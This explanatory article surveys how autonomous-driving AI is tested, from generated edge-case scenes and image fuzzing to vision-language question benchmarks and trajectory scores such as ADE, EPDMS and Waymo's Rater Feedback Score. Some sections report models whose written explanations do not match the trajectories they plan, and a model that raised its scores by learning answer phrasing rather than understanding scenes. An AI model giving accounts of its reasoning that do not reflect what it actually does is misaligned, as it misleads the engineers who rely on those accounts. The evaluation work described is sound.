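AI models can also propose scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that writes scenes as structured text, including conditions such as clutter, a narrow passage or an object hidden from view. The Unity game engine runs them with a navigation system in control. If the vehicle breaks a safety limit, the program flags the scene as an unknown hazard, Area 3 in ISO 21448. Safety engineers can then treat it as a known hazard and work on a remedy. Because the scene is stored as text, they can rerun it exactly after a change. The system partly answers Koopman's objection because it can combine conditions that no engineer had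 planned to combine, but it still needs some description of each condition.

Another method is to edit real recordings. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) took labelled street images and changed the colour of cars or added cars and pedestrians cut from other images. Their program updated the labels to match, so every new image was correctly labelled. They tested five perception systems on 150,000 of these images and found significant errors. In an earlier driving benchmark, labelling each image by hand took more than 90 minutes. At that rate, labelling 150,000 images would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work.

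The added objects have to look plausible. If a pasted pedestrian has the wrong lighting or floats above the pavement, a failure may result from the unrealistic image rather than a flaw in the perception system. Woodlief and colleagues therefore chose objects from images with a similar perspective and setting. They could also use only objects labeled in the original dataset. It had no label for a crashed car, so their program couldn't find one to paste into a street.

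Generative world models, which are neural networks trained on driving recordings, go further than editing single images. They produce new sensor data frame by frame in response to what the car does, so a tester might turn a dry street into a flooded one and test the car on it in closed loop. But floods are rare in the recordings, so the model is likely to be least reliable for the rare scenes that testers especially need. For example, it could produce realistic water but show other cars driving through water deep enough to make them float.

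### How closely do produced scenes match the road?

Woodlief and colleagues report that developers often repeat simulated tests in the physical world, because a failure may come from the simulator. The simulated traffic can be unrealistic, as well as the images. According to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, current traffic models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates even after researchers have fitted them to real data, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. A car may therefore pass through thousands of simulated junctions and meet very few reckless drivers.

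To measure the difference, testers can stage a set of scenes on a track, reproduce them on a computer and compare the results scene by scene. Overall agreement is a poor summary when failures are rare. Suppose they run 200 scenes both ways:

| | Passes in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the track | 178 | 2 |
| Fails on the track | 8 | 12 |

The simulation and the track tests agreed in 190 of 200 scenes (95%). But only 12 of the 20 failures on the track also occurred in simulation, so a developer relying on simulation would have missed 40% of them. The comparison also covers only scenes that are safe enough to stage. Testers can't easily check a simulated child running into the road against a real one, although they can use a dummy.

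### Who supplies the correct response?

A conventional simulator stores the facts of a scene, such as the depth of floodwater, but a world model that produces only images doesn't. If a tester asks such a model for water 50 centimetres deep, the water may look only 20 centimetres deep against the kerb, and the tester can't tell whether a car that drives on has failed.

Even a complete description of a scene doesn't determine what the car should do. The labels from Woodlief and colleagues' program can be used to test whether a perception system detects an added pedestrian, but they don't specify how the car should respond. The distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety don't cover disobeying a flagger, and the safety limits in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* may not either, unless someone adds a limit for it.

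*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how, under ISO 21448, people design scenarios around suspected weaknesses in the system and then set criteria for the vehicle's behaviour in them. This works for a few hundred scenes, but for a million generated ones, developers need general rules, with all their exceptions, or another AI model to propose the right response to each scene.

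Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable such proposals are. Gemini judged whether alternatives to the recorded car's action would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and human experts checked its labels and explanations. Before making corrections, the experts agreed with Gemini in 76.11% of cases. Gemini could refer to the recorded action, which a newly generated scene doesn't have. If it were right equally often on a million generated scenes, about 240,000 would need correcting. Checking all million at two minutes each would take people about 33,000 hours.

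Instead of checking every answer, testers could check a random sample to estimate the error rate, but that wouldn't identify the wrong answers in the unchecked scenes. They could also have two different AI models answer every scene and review only the disagreements. This saves work but misses any mistake that both models make. If both respond to a green light but not to a stop paddle, both will answer that the car should drive on, and the scene will enter the test with the wrong answer.

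## Can a driving model be tested by asking it questions?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A tester can show it the roadworks junction and ask what the worker's paddle means, who has priority or what the car should do. Detection scores don't measure whether a model can answer such questions, and a trajectory doesn't show why the model produced it. Developers began building VLMs into driving systems because the models' general knowledge may help in situations that rarely occur in driving data, and because VLMs can explain their decisions in words.

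Question-based tests are fairly easy to set up, because researchers can add questions to existing recordings such as nuScenes and don't need a simulator. But each question needs a reference answer, and a person or a program has to check whether the model's answer matches it.

### Marking an answer

Suppose the question is what the car should do at the roadworks junction, and the reference answer is "The car should stop in front of the worker." One model outputs "Halt until the flagger waves you through," which is right but unusually worded. Another gives the fluent but wrong answer "The car should not stop in front of the worker."

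The oldest automatic method compares words. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for sequences of two words, and so on up to four. The factor b lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. For the wrong answer, the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and b is 1, so BLEU is 0.66. The right answer has only the word "the" in common with the reference, and its BLEU is 0.

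ROUGE-L, which comes from text summarisation, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The wrong answer contains all nine words of the reference and adds one, so its recall is 9/9 and its precision is 9/10. This gives it an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.13 for the right answer.

Li, Tian and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* that sentences with opposite meanings can get similar scores from measures based on word overlap. Models can also raise their scores by learning the expected phrasing. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues tested DriveLM, a model trained on driving questions. On questions about what would happen next, DriveLM had by far the best score on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, but GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B did better when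 another AI model marked the same answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that the training had mostly taught DriveLM the answer template.

A second method is to train a model specifically to mark answers. Lingo-Judge, a language model from the driving question set LingoQA, was trained this way on driving data. Wagner and colleagues tested whether it could match short phrases for the same driving action, such as "speed up a little" and "accelerate slightly", and tell different actions apart. It scored 0.98 out of 1 in English, compared with 0.74 for ROUGE-L and 0.64 for BLEU, but 0.84 in Chinese. It would probably mark both answers about the worker correctly, though they are longer than the phrases in that test.

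A general AI model can also grade answers if it is given the question, the reference answer and a marking scheme. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo with a scheme that covered correctness, coherence and whether the explanation fitted the answer. Such a scheme can reward fluent mistakes. If it gives 60 points for the right action and 20 each for coherence and a fitting explanation, a model that wrongly answers "don't stop, because the light is green" could get 40 out of 100. Scores also vary with the instructions to the judge, and Li and colleagues report that they vary between runs and with style and the order of the material.

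Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, because a program can check whether the model picked the right option, such as "stop". But listing the options also helps the model, which may recognise "stop" as the right answer without being able to come up with it. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

| Marking method | "Halt until the flagger waves you through" (right) | "The car should not stop in front of the worker" (wrong) |
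|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Lingo-Judge | Probably accepted | Probably rejected |
| General model as judge | Probably a high score | Possibly 40 out of 100 with a fluent explanation |
| Multiple choice | Full marks for picking "stop" | No marks for picking "drive on" |

### Can a model answer without seeing the road?

An answer that gets full marks may not be based on the image. Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to check this. It contains 20,498 questions and 19,200 images, based on the question set that DriveLM was trained on. They tested 12 VLMs with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, and with no image. The damage included fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur and data errors.

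They first had to rebalance the questions. In the original set, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the recording car's own movement, so a model could do well by always choosing it. They also removed some hard cases, such as a car whose indicator light was the only sign that it was turning. These confuse people too at first glance, but drivers often depend on such clues.

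The table shows how often the models were right on multiple-choice perception questions, such as whether a particular car was going ahead or turning.

| Model | Correct with clean images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
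| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

People got 93.3% right with clean images. Four of the seven models did about as well without an image as with one. The models could often guess from the wording, because the question gave the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a vehicle in the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time and was right half the time, so about half the stored answers were presumably "going ahead" even after the rebalancing. GPT-4o therefore scored only nine points higher than a program that always gives that answer.

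The results with damaged images fit this explanation. People's accuracy fell sharply, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. This stability doesn't show that the models are robust, because damaging an image has little effect on a model that gets little information from it.

How well plausible answers scored without images depended on the model and the task. On planning questions, which a general model marked, GPT-4o's score fell only from 75.75 to 73.21, and four of the 12 models scored higher without images. On prediction questions, Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 49.35 to 5.57 and DriveLM from 44.33 to 4.70. Xie and colleagues' statement that scores with and without images are closely aligned is therefore too general.

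Some models became more cautious when the question mentioned the image damage. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and some replies were that the image was too poor to tell. If a car's lens is dirty, the best response may be to report that the image is too poor and slow down, but DriveBench marks such replies wrong.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. But the check is easy to do with any set of questions. Testers run the questions again without the images, and if the score stays the same, it is not evidence of perception.

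### Knowing the rule and applying it

A driving theory test can supply questions about world knowledge. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, by Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, introduces one for AI models, called DriveQA. For the text part, GPT-4o wrote 26,143 multiple-choice questions based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, and people checked them. For the image part, the team added 220 types of US traffic sign to a driving simulator and generated junctions where several cars arrive at once.

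GPT-4o answered 92% of the text questions correctly, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote them. It recognised about 94% of the signs. On the junction questions, which asked who should go first or give way, its answers were correct only 51% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of junction and the camera view. The handbooks contain the rules for those junctions (give way to traffic from the right, and to oncoming traffic when turning left), but to apply them, the model has to work out from the picture which car is to the right of which.

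A model's score also depends on how easy the wrong options are to rule out. When Wei and colleagues kept the same images but made the wrong options more similar to the right answer, such as other speed limits for a speed limit sign, GPT-4o's accuracy on signs fell from 94% to 79%.

VLADBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers more of the driving task. It has 12,000 questions with fixed answers about 2,000 still scenes and 3,000 video scenes from 12 public datasets. Its 29 tasks range from reading road markings to judging whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Most questions have between four and ten similar options. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, with 61.03 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 58.92.

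On most tasks, accuracy makes up 80% of these scores and following the required answer format makes up 20%. A model that always follows the format and gets half the answers right scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. The best model may therefore have been right only slightly more than half the time.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores varied a lot between kinds of question. It scored 80.58 on right of way, but 47.88 on how traffic signals relate to each other and to lanes, and 47.86 on choosing the car's next manoeuvre. Li and colleagues then added hints to the questions on relations by describing the signs and lanes in the scene. Scores on signals rose by up to 37% and scores on lanes by up to 73%, so part of the difficulty lay in perception. Even with the hints, scores on signals remained well below 60.

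### Does better perception go with better decisions?

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as AutoDriDM, tests perception and decisions in the same scenes. It has 6,650 questions about 1,295 front-camera images. Two tasks concern objects (which one matters most, and what state it is in), two concern the scene (weather, and special factors such as roadworks), and two concern decisions (the best action, and how risky another action would be). Two experienced drivers answered each question, and a third person settled disagreements.

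GPT-4.1 had the best average score, 64.84%. It recognised the weather and light in 92.54% of scenes, but scored only 46.44% on special factors, the category that would include a flagger or a closed lane. It chose the best action in 56.95% of all scenes and in 71.75% of those that annotators rated as high risk. This may be because slowing down or stopping is more often the right answer in dangerous scenes, which would favour a cautious model.

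Tang and colleagues calculated how scores on the six tasks were correlated for two models, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that good perception does not reliably lead to good decisions.

A correlation of 0.2 can matter more than it seems. The larger model identified the most important object in 68% of scenes and the best action in 55%. If the correlation between these results across scenes is 0.2, the model chooses the best action in about 62% of the scenes where it identified the object and about 40% of the others. With no correlation, both figures would be 55%. Lucky guesses also weaken the correlation in a multiple-choice test. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether perception or decision-making is the bottleneck, but it is a good reason to test both.

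Tang and colleagues also used 60 pairs of images that look nearly the same. LLaVA-7B chose the best action in 45% of the individual images but never got both images of a pair right. If its successes had been independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. A model that gave the same answer to both images would never get both right if the right actions differed. The best model, LLaVA-72B, was right on 48% of the images and on both images in 21% of pairs.

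### Do models act on their own answers?

None of these tests checks whether a model that answers "stop" would also plan to stop. Wagner and colleagues built KITScenes LongTail for this purpose. Its 1,000 scenarios last nine seconds each and come from two years of driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They include road closures, accidents, roadworks, snow, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A model gets camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "use right lane". It then outputs an explanation of its planned actions and a trajectory for the next five seconds.

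The team compares the explanation with the trajectory on four actions: speed and steering in the first three seconds, and speed and steering in the last two. Speed and steering each have five possible labels, with those for speed ranging from "decelerate strongly" to "accelerate strongly". Fixed thresholds determine the labels for the trajectory. Below 60 km/h, for example, an average change in speed of up to 0.6 m/s² counts as maintaining speed, and braking between 0.6 and 2.5 m/s² counts as slight deceleration.

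For the explanation, a small language model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then picks the label whose own list is most similar:

label = the label c with the highest cos(z, μ_c)

Here z stands for the text, μ_c for label c, and cos for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The agreement score is the share of the four actions for which the text and the trajectory have the same label.

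Suppose a car approaches the worker at 10 m/s. The model writes that it will slow down slightly, then brake strongly, and steer straight throughout. In its trajectory, the car slows to 8.5 m/s over the first three seconds and then brakes hard. The initial slowing averages 0.5 m/s², which counts as maintaining speed, so it doesn't match the written action. The other three actions match, so the agreement is 0.75, and the scenario doesn't count as full agreement.

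On the 400 test scenarios, the ten models were fully consistent with their own explanations in only 3% to 50% of cases. Alpamayo 2, Nvidia's driving model, planned the best trajectories and was fully consistent in 14% of cases, though it matched 56% of individual actions on average. Full consistency is a strict standard because all four actions must match. A model that matches each action 77% of the time, independently, would match all four in 35% of scenarios (0.77⁴).

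The lowest and highest figures, 3% for Molmo2-ER and 50% for Cosmos-Reason2, also call for some caution. These two robotics models often copied the car's past path instead of planning a new one, and when they did, the team substituted a path straight ahead at constant speed. Without them, the range is 14% to 44%.

### The multi-maneuver score

To judge which trajectories were good, Wagner and colleagues needed a score that allows for more than one manoeuvre. Each scenario has three reference trajectories, and each reference belongs to one of five categories:

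| Reference trajectory | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert's driving | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

A program finds the reference most similar to the model's trajectory. The similarity s is 1 if the two are within a permitted distance of each other, both lengthways and sideways, and it falls to 0 at twice that distance. For the first three categories, the multi-maneuver score is s times the reference's score, minus up to two points for jerky or winding driving. Before that deduction, a trajectory closest to the wrong-speed reference with a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, and one that matches no reference scores 3.5. A trajectory that resembles a crash closely enough scores 0.

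The team checked the score against closed-loop results. They recorded drives by a single model, SimLingo, in the Bench2Drive simulator and labelled reference trajectories at key moments. Across these drives, the multi-maneuver score had a correlation of 0.59 with the Driving Score, while distance from the expert's path had a correlation of −0.45. Squaring these correlations shows that the new score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results and distance for about 20%. This is an improvement, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and the evidence comes from one model in a simulator.

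The score can also undervalue good driving that doesn't match any reference trajectory. If the references stop three metres from the worker and a model stops ten metres away, it may match none of them and get 3.5. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06 but had a median of exactly 3.5, which suggests that many trajectories were not close to any reference. The score doesn't distinguish the good ones among these from the bad. Wagner and colleagues instead interpret the typical averages of around 4 as safe driving that ignores the instruction.

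### Was the stated action the better one?

When the explanation and trajectory disagreed, the stated action was usually better. Wagner and colleagues tested this by using a simple vehicle model to turn stated actions, such as "decelerate slightly", into trajectories, which they then scored. The last column shows how often these trajectories scored higher than the driving model's own, excluding ties.

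| Model | Type | Full agreement | Score of own trajectory | Score of stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| OneVL | Driving | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
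| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

Average scores rose for eight of the ten models, though the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash are no larger than the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most models reason well but fail to turn their reasoning into a trajectory. The exceptions are the two Alpamayo models, which are better at driving than at explaining.

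However, part of the gain may come from the vehicle model. The team had tuned it on expert drives from the same dataset but had not tuned the AI models this way. Molmo2-ER gained the most, but its own trajectories were the worst, and almost any sensible path would have improved on them. A useful control would be to give the vehicle model the same command in every scenario, "maintain speed, steer straight", and measure how much of the gain remains.

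### Could the classifier explain the disagreement?

If the program misreads the explanations, it will report disagreements that don't exist. Wagner and colleagues tested it on the same short phrases as Lingo-Judge, and it scored 0.99 in English and 0.95 on average across English, Spanish and Chinese. Even if it misread one action in 20, a model whose actions always matched its explanations would still show full agreement in about 81% of scenarios (0.95⁴), so simple misreading can't explain figures between 3% and 50%.

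But real explanations can be harder to classify than the test phrases. The general and robotics models had to choose their actions from a fixed list, so their answers are easy to classify. The four driving models wrote explanations in their own words, and the program had to assign a steering label even when the text, such as "slow down for the roadworks", didn't mention steering. When the team also accepted the program's second choice of label, average agreement rose by 6 to 11 percentage points for the driving models and by 1 to 5 points for the others. Alpamayo 2's agreement rose from 56% to 67%, so unclear wording probably accounts for some of its low score.

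The thresholds used to label trajectories can also create disagreements. The car that braked at 0.5 m/s² roughly matched its text answer, which was to slow slightly. Accepting a second label for the text does not correct this, because the error is in the trajectory's label. Testers could check how much this matters by counting neighbouring labels, such as "maintain" and "decelerate slightly", as a match.

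Wagner and colleagues found the strongest evidence that the disagreement is real without using the classifier. They removed the reasoning from the four driving models and scored their trajectories again. Scores rose from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA, and fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for OneVL. When they changed a setting in both Alpamayo models until the explanations were gibberish, the trajectories remained mostly sensible. OneVL's written explanation can't affect its trajectory because a separate part of the model writes it. The classifier may exaggerate the disagreement, but the explanations clearly have little influence on how these models drive.

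### What does a right answer show about driving?

A right answer is evidence that a model understood the scene if the model fails the same question without the image and the wrong options were plausible. It is weak evidence that the car would respond correctly, because the trajectory may not depend on the answer. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of bad driving, because the Alpamayo models planned reasonable trajectories while producing nonsensical text.

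Learning to answer questions may still improve driving a little. After Wei and colleagues trained InternVL-2.5-8B on DriveQA, its average distance from the human driver's path on nuScenes fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres. For a second model, the distance fell only from 2.98 to 2.91 metres. These are open-loop results, so they don't show that either model would drive more safely.

Questions are more useful when testers also record the model's planned path. For example, testers can show the model a road worker holding a sign with the STOP side facing the car, then with the SLOW side facing it, ask each time what the car should do, and compare the answers with the planned paths.

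| Answer | Trajectory | What testers should check next |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Other versions of the scene, such as dusk or a half-hidden paddle |
| Right | Wrong | Whether the trajectory depends on the answer at all |
| Wrong | Right | Whether the car stopped for another reason, such as the brake lights ahead |
| Wrong | Wrong | Whether the model can read the paddle and knows what it means |

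In the last case, simpler questions can narrow down the fault. If the model reads the word STOP correctly but answers that the green light takes priority, it lacks knowledge of the rule. If it describes the worker as a pedestrian waiting to cross, engineers should check perception first.

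## How can driving be scored when several responses are acceptable?

Before comparing a model's answer with its planned trajectory, a tester has to know whether the trajectory is good, and often several different trajectories would be. A car approaching a stopped lorry, for example, may wait behind it or pull around it, at a range of speeds. Benchmarks usually score trajectories by their distance from the path a human driver took, by a set of rules, or by human ratings. More recently, researchers have also trained AI models to judge them.

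### Distance from the human path

The simplest score is the average displacement error (ADE). It is the mean distance between the planned and the recorded position at a series of moments:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

where d₁ is the distance at the first moment and d_T the distance at the last. The final displacement error uses only d_T.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the worker with the STOP paddle stands in its lane, 28 metres ahead. The human driver brakes at 2 m/s² and stops three metres short. One model brakes a little harder, at 2.5 m/s², and stops eight metres short. Another brakes at only 1.68 m/s² and hits the worker after 4.5 seconds, at about 9 km/h.

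| Distance travelled after | Human driver | Model that stops early | Model that hits the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.0 m | 8.8 m | 9.2 m |
| 2 seconds | 16.0 m | 15.0 m | 16.6 m |
| 3 seconds | 21.0 m | 18.8 m | 22.4 m |
| 4 seconds | 24.0 m | 20.0 m | 26.6 m |
| 5 seconds | 25.0 m | 20.0 m | 29.0 m |
| Average displacement error | – | 2.5 m | 1.8 m |

The model that hits the worker gets the better score, because the formula contains no information about where the worker is.

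Averaging over many scenes doesn't solve this. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) compared several scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator and found that ADE had almost no correlation with those results. ADE also counts any departure from the recorded driver's trajectory as error, so if that driver ran a red light, a model that stops gets a large error.

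ADE remains common because it requires only the recording. Waymo uses it to break ties in its competition for end-to-end models, but measures the distance from the path that raters scored highest instead of the recorded path.

### Scoring by rules

NAVSIM's rule-based score is called the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), after a planner that uses the same formula to choose between its own trajectories. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a program simulates the car following its planned path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the model doesn't get to revise its plan during the four seconds of the simulation. The score for a scene is

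PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

with five subscores between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision and 1 if it doesn't, with ½ for some cases. A collision while the car is standing still doesn't count.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.
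- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply.

Causing a serious collision or leaving the drivable area reduces the whole score to 0, because the first two subscores multiply everything else. But the model that brakes too gently would hit the worker after 4.5 seconds, half a second after the simulation ends. The collision subscore (NC) stays at 1, so only the time-to-collision subscore (TTC) can reflect the danger, by removing 5/12 of the score.

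*S2Planner* also warns against putting a benchmark's average subscores into the formula. Suppose a model leaves the road in one scene and doesn't move in another, with all other subscores perfect in both. It scores 0 and 7/12, an average of 0.29. Applying the formula to the average subscores gives 0.5 × 9.5/12 = 0.40.

The second edition of NAVSIM uses an extended version, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

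DDC penalises driving against the traffic, and TLC penalises ignoring traffic lights. HC replaces the old comfort term and considers the car's previous motion, while EC penalises abrupt changes between consecutive plans. LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the lane-keeping rule doesn't apply at junctions, where the lane data may be unreliable.

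### When a rule should give way

Suppose a lorry has stopped at the side of the road and partly blocks the lane. One trajectory moves out around it for three seconds and covers 90% of the reference distance. Another stays in the middle of the lane, creeps up behind the lorry and covers 60%. If the other subscores are all 1, the first scores (4.5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.84 and the second scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.88. Under these weights, leaving the centre of the lane for that long lowers the score as much as falling short by 40% of the reference distance.

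*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case like this from NAVSIM's recordings. Song and colleagues also scored the recorded human drivers, who were trained operators. On the test recordings, these drivers averaged 0.90, with 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress. After reviewing low-scoring scenes, Song and colleagues concluded that the drivers often had a good reason for leaving the centre of the lane or slowing down.

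Cao and colleagues had already added a partial remedy. If the recorded driver broke a rule in a scene, EPDMS ignores the same violation by the model and sets the subscore to 1. When the recorded driver also went around the lorry, the first trajectory's score rises to 0.97, higher than the second's. Song and colleagues evidently left this filter out, since with it no human driver could score below 1 for lane keeping. Their criticism therefore applies only in part to the current version.

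The filter gives the right result when a worker waves traffic through a red light, since the recorded driver will have gone through too. But it also excuses every model that runs a red light the recorded driver ran by mistake, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures. Because the score still depends on what one person did, a model that safely goes around the lorry loses the marks for lane keeping if the recorded driver chose to wait.

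The filter has also made published scores harder to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks the older EPDMS figures with an asterisk because the program that produced them predates a correction to the filter.

A filter cannot add a missing rule, so EPDMS can favour a car that ignores the paddle, just as a simulator with no rule for the paddle can. If the reference planner continues under the green light at 10 m/s, it covers 40 metres in four seconds. A car that stops for the worker after 20 metres gets half marks for progress and scores 0.84, while one that drives past at a safe distance scores 1. *DriveVLA-M0* defines the filter so that it would excuse the stopping car's low progress only if the recorded driver had made no progress at all.

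*WOD-E2E* raises two other objections to PDMS. The first is that the collision check needs the labelled position and future path of every object, but something like a flock of birds on the road has no fixed outline, so it is hard to say when the car would reach it. The second is that a car might reasonably put two wheels off the road in an emergency, for example to avoid someone falling from a scooter. DAC then drops to 0 and so does the total, the same score the car would get for running the person over. EPDMS removes this penalty only if the recorded driver also left the road.

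Rule-based scores can still be useful for comparing models despite these failures. Cao and colleagues added a second stage to the test, using artificial camera images, prepared in advance, from places the car might have reached after four seconds. The model plans again from each place, and the scores from places nearest to the end of its first plan get the most weight. The product of the two stages' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The two-stage test runs the model about 13 times per scene, while nuPlan runs it 80 times.

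That comparison left out the subscores for traffic lights, lane keeping and changes of plan, because nuPlan doesn't support them in closed loop. It is therefore good evidence for the collision and progress rules, but it didn't test the disputed lane-keeping rule. It also doesn't show how well the score predicts driving on real roads, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### How people rate trajectories

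In WOD-E2E, trained raters mark several trajectories for each rare scene. A rater first watches the whole 20-second recording to understand what the driver has to decide. The rater then picks the critical moment, the earliest frame where the event is visible and the car has begun to respond, and notes why they chose it. Models also receive the car's past speed, so braking that has just begun may hint at the right decision.

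A machine-learning model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. A program sorts these by speed, acceleration and lane changes and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these. At least one must be appropriate, and the others should show different behaviour, which may be worse. The rater can play the scene forward to see how each trajectory fits the recorded movements of other road users.

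Each of the three starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault:

| Criterion | Deduction for a fault |
|---|---|
| Safety, including near misses | 2 |
| Compliance with traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | 2 |
| Unnecessary or sudden braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 |

A gentle stop in front of the worker keeps all 10 points, and a needlessly hard stop gets 9. Driving past the paddle, close to the worker, is both illegal and unsafe, so the standard deductions leave 6. But *WOD-E2E* gives 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory. The dangerous trajectory therefore falls below the minimum only if raters deduct more, which they may do when several faults coincide.

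Song and colleagues object that without a public marking scheme, nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8. The published deductions answer much of that objection, since an 8 normally means one major fault or two minor ones. Their other objection, the cost of the ratings, still stands. The multi-maneuver score of KITScenes LongTail is simpler in that it gives each category of trajectory a fixed value.

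### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's trajectory will rarely coincide with one that somebody has rated. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore allows some tolerance around the position of each rated trajectory after three and after five seconds:

| | Lengthwise limit | Sideways limit |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| After 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

The limits shrink at low speed. They are multiplied by a scale that is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s and 1 from 11 m/s upwards. In between, with v as the initial speed of the rated trajectory, it is

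scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

Within the limits, the model gets the full rating s. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the lengthwise error divided by its limit or the sideways error divided by its limit, whichever is larger.

Suppose a rated trajectory has a score of 10 and an initial speed of 6.2 m/s. The scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8 / 9.6 = 0.75, so the lengthwise limit after five seconds is 0.75 × 7.2 = 5.4 metres. After three seconds the model's position is within the limits, so the score there is 10. After five seconds it is 8.1 metres off lengthwise, so e is 8.1 / 5.4 = 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16. The mean of the two scores is 6.58, provided neither of the other rated trajectories is a better match.

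Waymo also sets a minimum score of 4, but its two descriptions of this rule differ. According to *WOD-E2E*, the program averages the scores for three and five seconds and raises the mean to 4 if it is lower, so the example stays at 6.58. According to Waymo's competition page, trajectories outside the limits get a 4. If the program applies this separately at each time, the 3.16 becomes 4 and the mean becomes 7.0. For comparison, the three improvements Waymo tried on its own baseline model together raised the model's average score from 7.14 to 7.39.

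The descriptions also differ on which rating counts. Suppose a model's trajectory is within the limits of two rated trajectories, one scored 9 and the other 5, and is closer to the one scored 5. *WOD-E2E* uses the highest result, 9, while the competition page uses the score of the closest trajectory, 5. Anyone who implements the score from the text alone has to choose between these versions.

Under either version, a trajectory far from all three rated ones gets a 4. One model got a 4 for turning right in a scene where every rated trajectory turned left. A sensible response that was also far from the rated trajectories would have got the same score. Under the competition page's wording, copying a trajectory that raters scored at 2 earns only a 2, so a bad trajectory far from all the rated ones would score higher.

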